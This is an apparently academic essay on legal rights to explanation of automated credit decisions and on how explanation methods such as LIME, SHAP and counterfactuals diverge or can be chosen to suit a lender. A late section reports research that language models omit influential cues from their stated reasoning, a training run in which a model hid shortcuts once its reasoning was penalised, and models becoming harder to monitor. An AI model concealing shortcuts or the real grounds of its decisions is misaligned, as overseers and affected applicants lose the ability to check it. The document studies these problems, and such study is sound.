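In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority issued draft guidelines on the duty to explain automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that they distinguish a general explanation, which an organisation should offer before it decides, from a specific one given on request. The specific explanation should include the data used, the weight of each factor in that decision, and intermediate results such as scores. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA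 opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes one of the draft's examples of bad practice, a letter telling an applicant that she had scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The recommended version says that the amount she asked to borrow had the most significant impact. The authority doubts that current methods can explain the most opaque models well enough, and wants organisations to determine whether they can before deploying such a model.

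### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy. Without secrecy, competitors could copy a credit agency's formula that took years to develop, and borrowers could learn to manipulate it. Under the GDPR's preamble, access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to a refusal of all information.

As a rule, Austrian law excluded access to personal data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held in CK's case that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a state may not fix the result in advance. A company that claims secrecy must now give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal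 other people's data.

The applicant benefits mainly because the company no longer decides its own claim. An official who sees the formula may also notice that the explanation does not match it. But the applicant has to bring a complaint first, and the authority needs staff who can understand the model. Even then, she may end up relying on an official's assurance instead of the company's. Under the Dutch draft guidelines, a general worry about commercial interests would not justify withholding anything. An organisation would have to identify the specific interest, tell the person that it had limited the explanation, and say why.

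### How other laws compare

Several laws, including the GDPR, now cover the refused applicant, depending on where she lives. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a right to an explanation, and Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive deals specifically with loans. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

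| Law | What triggers it | Who must explain | What they must explain | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A decision made solely by automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | To let her express a view and contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a high-risk system, that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | To give her a basis for exercising her rights |
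| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The creditor | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | To support human intervention, including a review if she asks for one |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | The controller | Information about the decision | To accompany her rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
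| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refusal of credit or other adverse action, automated or not | The creditor | The specific, principal reasons | To deter discrimination, inform applicants and expose mistakes |

The conditions that trigger these rights differ more than the wording of the rights suggests. Suppose a loan officer seriously considers the applicant's file and then follows the model's recommendation. The decision no longer rests solely on automated processing, so the GDPR's special rules probably do not apply, and neither do the British safeguards. The AI Act may still apply, because it covers decisions a person bases on a system's output, though its preamble narrows this to decisions based "mainly" on that output. The Consumer Credit Directive requires only that the assessment involve automated processing. In the United States, the officer's role makes no difference.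 A bank can therefore avoid some of these duties by adding a careful human reviewer, which may improve the decision but leave the applicant with less right to an explanation.

Most of the duties fall on the organisation that dealt with the applicant, even if it bought its model from someone else. A deployer can describe an AI system's role in its procedure without knowing how the system works, but it would find it much harder to explain the logic of the processing, as the Consumer Credit Directive requires, without the supplier's cooperation. Only the GDPR, as the Court read it in SCHUFA, clearly imposes such duties on the company that produced the score.

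The applicant also has to know that she can ask for an explanation, because under the European laws she generally has to request one for her own case. PPC Land reports a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention. An American lender must send her either the reasons or a notice that she can ask for them, normally within 30 days of receiving her completed application.

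American law is the most specific about what an explanation must contain, and in one respect the least demanding. Regulation B requires a lender to name the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant, and these must be the factors it actually used. It may not simply tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. But the official commentary allows the lender to write "length of residence" without saying that her residence was too short or how long would have been enough. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose that even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

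A bare label such as "length of employment" commits the lender to very little, because the lender could give that reason and still treat another applicant in almost any way. For credit profiles, the Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. That would be more useful here because it would indicate where the threshold lay in the applicant's case.

The British provisions, as written, require even less. The safeguards in Article 22C include giving people information about decisions made about them, but the article does not mention logic or reasons. The UK has kept its right of access to meaningful information about the logic involved, but its courts do not have to follow the ruling in CK's case, which came after Brexit. The larger change is to the default rule. Rijo notes that since 5 February 2026 organisations may make significant automated decisions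 if they provide the safeguards, but face stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22D lets ministers make further rules about what counts as meaningful human involvement. The British regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted on draft guidance between March and May.

The American duty has the most clearly stated purpose. According to a 1976 Senate report, lenders who know they must explain their decisions should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants should learn where their credit record is weak and be able to correct any mistake the lender relied on. The European laws connect explanation more closely to contesting the decision. The purpose affects what makes an explanation good. An applicant who accepts a refusal and wants to do better next time needs to know what she can change, whereas one who wants to contest it may care most about a factor she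 can't change.

### Which of these rules apply now

Several of these laws changed in 2026. An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review (2026), it postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The effect on Article 86, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, is less clear. The article is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, so delaying the obligations on high-risk systems need not delay the right to an explanation. But a bank might argue that a right tied to high-risk systems cannot operate before the rules for those systems do, so a cautious applicant would not rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

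For an ordinary consumer loan, this uncertainty may not matter much. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. The uncertainty will matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected on the advice of an AI system. The directive has a different weakness because it takes effect through national legislation, which member states were supposed to adopt by November 2025. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026), the Dutch finance minister first consulted the data protection authority on one of the implementing decrees in January 2026.

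Article 22 of the GDPR still had its original wording in autumn 2026, but it may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the AI Act amendment was one part of a larger package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a controller may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. In August 2026, PPC Land described this part as still a proposal.

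In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, issued two circulars on algorithmic lending. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they could not just tick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025 after a change of administration. But the circulars only interpreted the duty to give specific reasons. That duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders would owe it even without the circulars.

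### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerned human review more than explanation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case started with complaints from 171 French drivers and moved to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked.

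In the Dutch authority's statement, which PPC Land quotes, deputy chair Monique Verdier said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being." The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, likewise wrote in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations were automated decisions because no human took part in them. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its general practice of automated decision-making. The published summaries do not show how much of the fine was for this breach. Neither finding depended on whether Uber had adequately explained a particular deactivation to the driver, and even a perfect explanation would not have made up for the lack of human involvement.

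Uber has appealed the fine. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, which gives the amount in dollars, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. The dispute is therefore partly about what happened inside Uber, and better explanations at the time might have helped to settle it. In an earlier, separate case brought by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that the human role in several of Uber's deactivations had been little more than symbolic, and ordered the company to give the drivers information about how it had made those decisions.

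### What the texts leave undefined

None of these laws specifies how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. The British text refers to "meaningful human involvement", the AI Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, and the Court of Justice asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. An officer who overturns one refusal in fifty might satisfy one of these tests but not another.

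It is also unclear how complete an explanation has to be. The Court of Justice requires it to be concise and to describe the principles actually applied, but these demands conflict for a model with several hundred trees. The American commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but forty inputs may have counted against them. The laws do not specify how much a company may omit before an explanation becomes misleading, or how to measure whether it matches the model. It is uncertain whether a bank would breach its duty by honestly giving an explanation from a method that is often wrong.

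The laws also offer little to an applicant who accepts the explanation but objects to the factor. She might learn exactly how the bank treated her change of address and still have no legal ground for complaint, unless another rule limits which factors lenders may use. The German statute at issue in the SCHUFA case contained such rules. It prohibited scores based exclusively on address data and required agencies to use only data whose relevance they could demonstrate by a recognised statistical method. Under rules like these, an applicant who learned that her change of address counted against her could dispute whether it should have been used.

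Finally, the provisions on explanation do not settle what happens to a decision when the explanation is bad. A court can send a badly reasoned decision back to an American agency, but none of the provisions compared here invalidates a lender's refusal because the lender explained it badly. The lender may instead face an order to explain, a fine or a claim for compensation. CK won the right to an explanation of why Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk, but not the right to the phone contract or a new decision about it.

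## What explanation methods compute and how faithful they are

A bank that wants to explain why it refused someone credit will probably use one of three techniques. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names them as the post-hoc methods that researchers have studied most in credit scoring. The third technique, counterfactual explanation, states a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The three techniques measure different things, so they can explain the same refusal differently even when the bank has computed all of them correctly.

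This is easiest to see in a model so small that nobody needs an explanation of it. Suppose the bank considers only whether an applicant has a stable job and whether her debts are low, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.6. The scores are:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Unstable job | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The applicant has an unstable job and high debt, so she scores 0.3 and the bank refuses her. It is hard to say how much her job counted against her, because its effect depends on her debt. A stable job would add 0.2 to her score with her current debt, but 0.5 if her debt were low. Any method that gives the job a single number has to combine these two effects somehow.

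### LIME: a simple imitation of the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME does not describe the whole model. It builds a simple formula, called a local surrogate, that imitates the model for people who resemble the applicant. The software makes many altered copies of her data, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that stay closest to the original. It then finds the linear formula that best fits those scores and reports the coefficients as the importance of each input. In symbols, it looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

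$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $z$ is an altered copy, $f(z)$ is the model's score for that copy, and $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises long formulas, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance.

Two yes-or-no inputs give four possible versions of the applicant, few enough to work out the surrogate by hand. The variable $s$ is 1 in a version with a stable job, and $d$ is 1 in a version with low debt. If all four versions count equally, the best fit is $g = 0.225 + 0.35s + 0.25d$. If $\sigma$ is smaller, so that a version with one change counts a quarter as much as the original and the version with both changes counts a sixteenth, the best fit becomes $g = 0.288 + 0.26s + 0.16d$. The coefficient for low debt falls by more than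 a third, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

Neither formula gives even her own score of 0.3 exactly. No linear formula could fit all four cases, because the effect of the job depends on the debt. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may have no faithful explanation of this kind if it is highly non-linear even for cases close to the person's. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits and telling the user the result.

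Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such surrogates to scientific models. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but becomes inaccurate at very large and very small scales, and engineers know roughly where this happens. A surrogate is similarly useful to someone who knows where it stops working, but a refused applicant who receives two coefficients in a letter doesn't know this.

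LIME has a better record as a tool for engineers. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, a classifier that sorted online posts as being about Christianity or atheism was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. An engineer who sees a word like that can remove it and retrain the classifier.

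### SHAP: dividing up a difference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the gain or loss is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The software starts from the reference, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the score moves at each step. Because the order affects the size of the steps, it averages over every possible order. The result for input $i$ is its Shapley value:

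$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which those before $i$ are exactly the ones in $S$.

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with somebody who has a stable job and low debt, and therefore scores 0.9. Changing that person's job status to match the applicant's lowers the score to 0.4, and then changing the debt to match lowers it to 0.3. In the other order, changing the debt lowers the score to 0.5, and then changing the job status lowers it to 0.3. Job status therefore lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the order, an average of 0.35. Debt lowers it by 0.1 or 0.4, an average of 0.25. Together, the two averages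 account for the whole difference of 0.6.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties. First, the attributions plus the reference score equal the applicant's score exactly, which is not true of LIME. Second, a missing input gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its attribution does not fall.

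The theorem specifies how to divide the difference between two scores, but the bank must still choose whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose it instead compares her with somebody who has a stable job, high debt and a score of 0.5. Her debt is the same as that person's, so switching it changes nothing. The Shapley values are then −0.20 for the job and 0 for the debt, and the explanation no longer gives debt as a reason for the refusal. Lundberg and Lee start from the average output over a whole data set. If half the people in it were like the first reference and half like the second, the values would be −0.275 for the job and −0.125 for the debt, so the values depend on whose data the bank includes.

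In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation B gives lenders that use a scoring system two acceptable reference groups for explaining a decision. They may compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or with all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same decision.

A real model's inputs are related, which adds another complication. When the software fills in the inputs it has not yet switched, it often treats them as independent, so it may combine the applicant's small income with somebody else's large mortgage. The explanation then depends partly on how the model scores kinds of applicants who rarely exist. The software could use only realistic combinations of inputs, but this can give a non-zero value to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one it does use. The bank would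 then be giving the applicant a reason that had no effect on the score.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that would have worked

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, joined the computer scientist Chris Russell in proposing a type of explanation that companies could give without disclosing their models. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes it as a statement that a person got one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have got another if those variables had been different and everything else the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The software looks for altered data $x'$ that minimise

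$$\lambda\,[f(x')-y']^2+\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $y'$ is the score the applicant needed. The software raises $\lambda$ until the score of the altered data is close enough to $y'$. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the median on input $k$. Dividing by it puts months and euros on the same scale, and adding up absolute differences tends to favour changes to only a few inputs.

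In the small model, a stable job alone would bring the applicant's score to 0.5, and low debt alone would bring it to 0.4. Neither is enough, so the counterfactual requires changing both.

With a larger model, there is usually more than one counterfactual to choose from. Suppose the applicant would get the loan if she owed €3,000 less, or if she had been in her job for sixteen months longer. If people's debts typically differ from the median by €6,000 and their time in a job by 48 months, dividing each change by the typical difference gives distances of 0.5 and 0.33. The formula therefore selects the longer time in the job, because people's job histories vary a lot. It doesn't measure whether waiting would be easier for her than repaying €3,000. The 2017 paper treats this measure of distance as a first choice to be refined for each use, and recommends giving people several counterfactuals.

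### One refusal, five accounts

The bank now has at least five explanations for why it refused the loan. LIME's numbers are positive because they measure what a better value would add, while SHAP's are negative because they measure what the applicant's value took away.

| Method and setting | Job | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all versions equal | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| LIME, closer versions favoured | 0.26 | 0.16 |
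| SHAP, compared with stable job and low debt | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| SHAP, compared with stable job and high debt | −0.20 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Must change | Must change |

None of these contains a mistake, but some could easily mislead her. If the bank used the reference person with high debt, it would name her job as the only reason for the refusal. She might then find a stable job, reapply, score 0.5 and be refused again. The larger job figure of 0.35 could also mislead her. Adding it to her score of 0.3 gives 0.65, which is above the threshold, but a stable job would raise her score only to 0.5.

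The mathematics does not determine which explanation the law requires. The Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which points towards counterfactuals. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, which a lender can take from a ranked list of attributions. Under the Dutch draft guidelines, an explanation should give the weight of each factor in the decision, but in this model the job's weight is undefined until someone chooses a comparison.

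### How often the methods disagree

Most of the evidence that this happens in practice dates from before 2025. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

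The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four data sets. One set covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs for each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, which had twenty inputs for each. It also tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

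Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Some of the explanations may have conflicted because the methods measure different things, as in the loan example. If so, the conflicts are weaker evidence against the methods, but that does not help someone who receives only one explanation and takes it as the reason for the decision.

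Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but their rankings of these inputs had a correlation of only 0.43, too weak to rule out chance. Because American lenders have to pick out a few principal reasons, the order could determine which ones an applicant is given.

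Pratama and Tseng also report that the direction of income's effect varied across applicants, with the more common sign appearing in 53% of cases. This nearly even split is not by itself a sign of instability. SHAP measures each person against an average, so a sensible model would count income in favour of people who earn more than average and against people who earn less.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) held a classifier fixed and grouped one input, age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Yet 45% to 94% of people, depending on the version of the experiment, saw a large change in their SHAP explanation while their predicted class stayed the same. LIME's explanations changed less than SHAP's, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers reran the method.

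Agreement among several methods doesn't guarantee that an explanation is reliable, because they can all leave out something important. *XALIGN* (2026) reports one input in the German loan data for which three attribution methods agreed with each other but a method based on if-then rules contradicted them. Engineers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different methods explain it more similarly, which might help a bank avoid difficult questions.

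### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even an exactly computed attribution can leave the applicant uninformed. For example, another bank also gives 0.9 to people with a stable job and low debt and 0.3 to people with neither, but it gives more than the first bank does to people with only one of the two.

| | Both | Stable job only | Low debt only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
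| More generous bank | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.3 |

The applicant's Shapley values, calculated relative to somebody who has both advantages, are −0.35 and −0.25 at both banks. A stable job alone would get her the loan at the more generous bank but not at the original one. Because the two explanations are identical, she cannot tell from them whether a stable job would be enough.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this. The theorem covers SHAP and every other attribution method that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the numbers assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's score and a reference score. Linear means that an input which acts independently of the others gets the number it would get on its own. For any such method, it is possible to construct two models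 that receive the same attribution for a person, even though slightly raising an input would raise that person's score in one model and lower it in the other.

The consequence is that no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a certain behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the model does not. A coin toss that makes no use of the model can reach the limit. A positive attribution does not mean that raising the input would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the input makes no difference. In the loan example, debt can receive a value of zero even though the applicant cannot get the loan without reducing it.

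The theorem applies to families of models, such as neural networks, that are flexible enough to include many functions made of straight segments. A boosted-tree model produces steps instead, so the proof as it stands does not cover it, but the example of the two banks shows that the same ambiguity can arise without curves or slopes. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models trained on real data, training ten neural networks on each of several standard data sets. SHAP did little better than guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would help. On tabular data, simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better.

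They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For example, a bank can change "unstable job" to "stable job" in an applicant's file, rerun the model, and tell her that she would have scored 0.5 with a stable job. This method is less elegant than a Shapley value, but it answers the question she is likely to ask.

These results seem to conflict with *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), which scored exact SHAP 5 out of 5 on two parts of faithfulness and LIME only 2. Those scores are expert judgements based on earlier research, not measurements, and SHAP got only 3 for covering the model's full rationale. The apparent conflict arises mostly because the teams want an explanation to match different things. SHAP matches the model in that it exactly divides up one difference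 in the model's scores. It does not tell a person what would happen if she changed something, which many people would expect from a faithful explanation.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and that attributing the output to groups of inputs can avoid the failure. In the loan example, the bank could report that job and debt together lowered the applicant's score by 0.6. This avoids dividing the 0.6 arbitrarily between the two, but it also gives her less information to act on.

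*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a newer impossibility result, with a computer-checked proof, for overall rankings of a model's inputs, such as a bank might give its regulator. When inputs are closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. The core of the proof is a case with two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio of debt to income. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete one must put one input above the other, so a ranking that is both gets one of the models wrong.

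The authors found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie between interchangeable inputs. Averaging is sensible for a bank studying its own lending, but less suitable for explaining a single refusal, because only one of those models made the decision. The theorem suggests that the bank might have given a different main reason if it had retrained the model, but it doesn't show that an explanation of the original model is wrong.

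### When the bank chooses the explanation

The discussion so far has assumed that the bank is honest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for a fault, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Their main example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank would prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so.

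A bank can get such an explanation without lying, through legitimate choices of method, settings, reference data and even the model. For an ordinary black-box model trained on the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In another experiment, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions for a medical data set, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for people who got the same prediction from both. In a simple constructed case, changing only the reference data moved almost all the importance from one input to another.

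More fundamentally, they claim that a complicated model contains no single true reason that the bank could be hiding. If that is right, an outsider who suspects the bank of picking a convenient explanation cannot prove it by producing the correct one. The loan example supports this claim, since all five accounts were accurate. But some explanations are false, such as one that names an input the model ignores, and an examiner who can run the model can detect many of these.

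A lender can also deliberately rig an explanation. Researchers have shown that someone who controls a model can make LIME or SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless inputs while the model still bases its real decisions on a protected trait such as race. Krishna and colleagues list this among the methods' known weaknesses and call it "fair washing". Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who reads the code could in principle detect some tampering, but would find it much harder to object to a convenient choice among respectable options.

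An accurate explanation can omit a protected trait that affected the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* tested a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. The counterfactuals changed race for Black students but not for white students. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's prediction for that person depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result.

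A regulator could answer Bordt and colleagues by prescribing the method, the settings and the reference group, much as accounting rules limit how companies value their assets. The chosen comparison would still be partly arbitrary, but the bank could no longer pick whichever one suited it in each case. This would solve much of the problem, but not all of it, because the bank would still design the model, and two models that are about equally accurate can produce different explanations.

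Bordt and colleagues prefer to let an outside examiner test the model. To check the bank's explanations, the examiner must be able to run the model on data of her choice, which also lets her look for discrimination directly. They conclude that the explanations are then useless to her, which seems too strong, since an explanation might suggest where to look first. But she should not rely on it, and the applicant, who cannot run the model, has nothing else. Even an explanation that looks absurd may not help the applicant much because, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), it shows an error somewhere near her case but not necessarily in it.

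### Reasons written by language models

Neither applicants nor loan officers want to read a list of numbers, so some developers have a language model turn the attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng built such a system for their loan data. They gave the model the four most important inputs, with the direction of each effect, and asked for two or three sentences. In the case they audited, the text reversed three of the four directions, presenting factors that lowered the applicant's risk as raising it. This was only one case, and the model was very small, with 2.7 billion parameters. A current model would probably copy the directions more reliably. Whichever model is used, software can compare the text with the numbers before the bank sends the letter.

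No such check is available when a language model makes the decision itself. If a bank gives the model an application and asks for a recommendation with reasons, the reasons read much like a loan officer's memo. But the model produces them in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the recommendation.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports the standard test of this problem. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step through multiple-choice questions, and added a cue that should not have affected their answers. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". This and similar cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting answers that the cue favoured, and only one mentioned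 the cue. In questions about people from different social groups, the models also gave answers that fitted stereotypes and justified them with other details in the question.

As in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment on judges, the researchers found the influence by changing one factor rather than by reading the stated reasons. Such experiments are much easier with a language model, because anyone with access can run it thousands of times on slightly different files.

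Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which might have made their stated reasons more faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. This was better than the 2023 result, but the reasoning still usually left out the hint.

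Training can make the omission worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A lender could make a similar mistake by training a model to stop giving reasons that would get the bank into trouble. Those reasons might then disappear from the memo but still affect loan decisions.

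Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If these trends continue, the reasons a model states may become a poorer guide to its decisions as models improve.

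### Looking inside the model

Researchers have also studied models' internal computation directly, rather than relying on the reasons models state. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

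This kind of work could eventually give a bank independent evidence of whether a stated reason had any influence, which the language model's prose does not provide. It is not yet reliable enough to support a letter to an applicant. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still thought that other methods could not fully replace visible reasoning. A bank that rents its model from an outside company may also lack access to the model's internals.

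After complete success, the bank would still have to decide what to omit from a short explanation to the applicant and whom to compare her with. Its engineers already face these choices with a boosted-tree model, even though they can see everything inside it. Even in the fully visible model with four scores, two reasonable choices of comparison gave different answers about whether her debt was a reason for the refusal.

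## Whether technical explanations can do the work of legal reasons

Suppose the bank's lawyer asks an engineer whether the loan model is explainable, and the engineer says yes, meaning that SHAP will produce a set of numbers for any applicant. The lawyer takes this to mean that the bank can tell applicants why it refused them, and drafts the refusal letter accordingly. Both have used "explainable" correctly by the standards of their own fields. They may not discover the misunderstanding until an applicant asks why the bank should count a change of address against her and nobody can answer.

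### What each field means by an explanation

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that machine learning researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. The paper defines explainability as the degree to which a person can understand "the reasons behind a system's decisions", and explainable AI (XAI) as the methods that explain a complex model's predictions in terms people can follow. "Reasons" here means whatever in the data and the calculation led to the output, whether or not anyone has offered it as a justification for that output.

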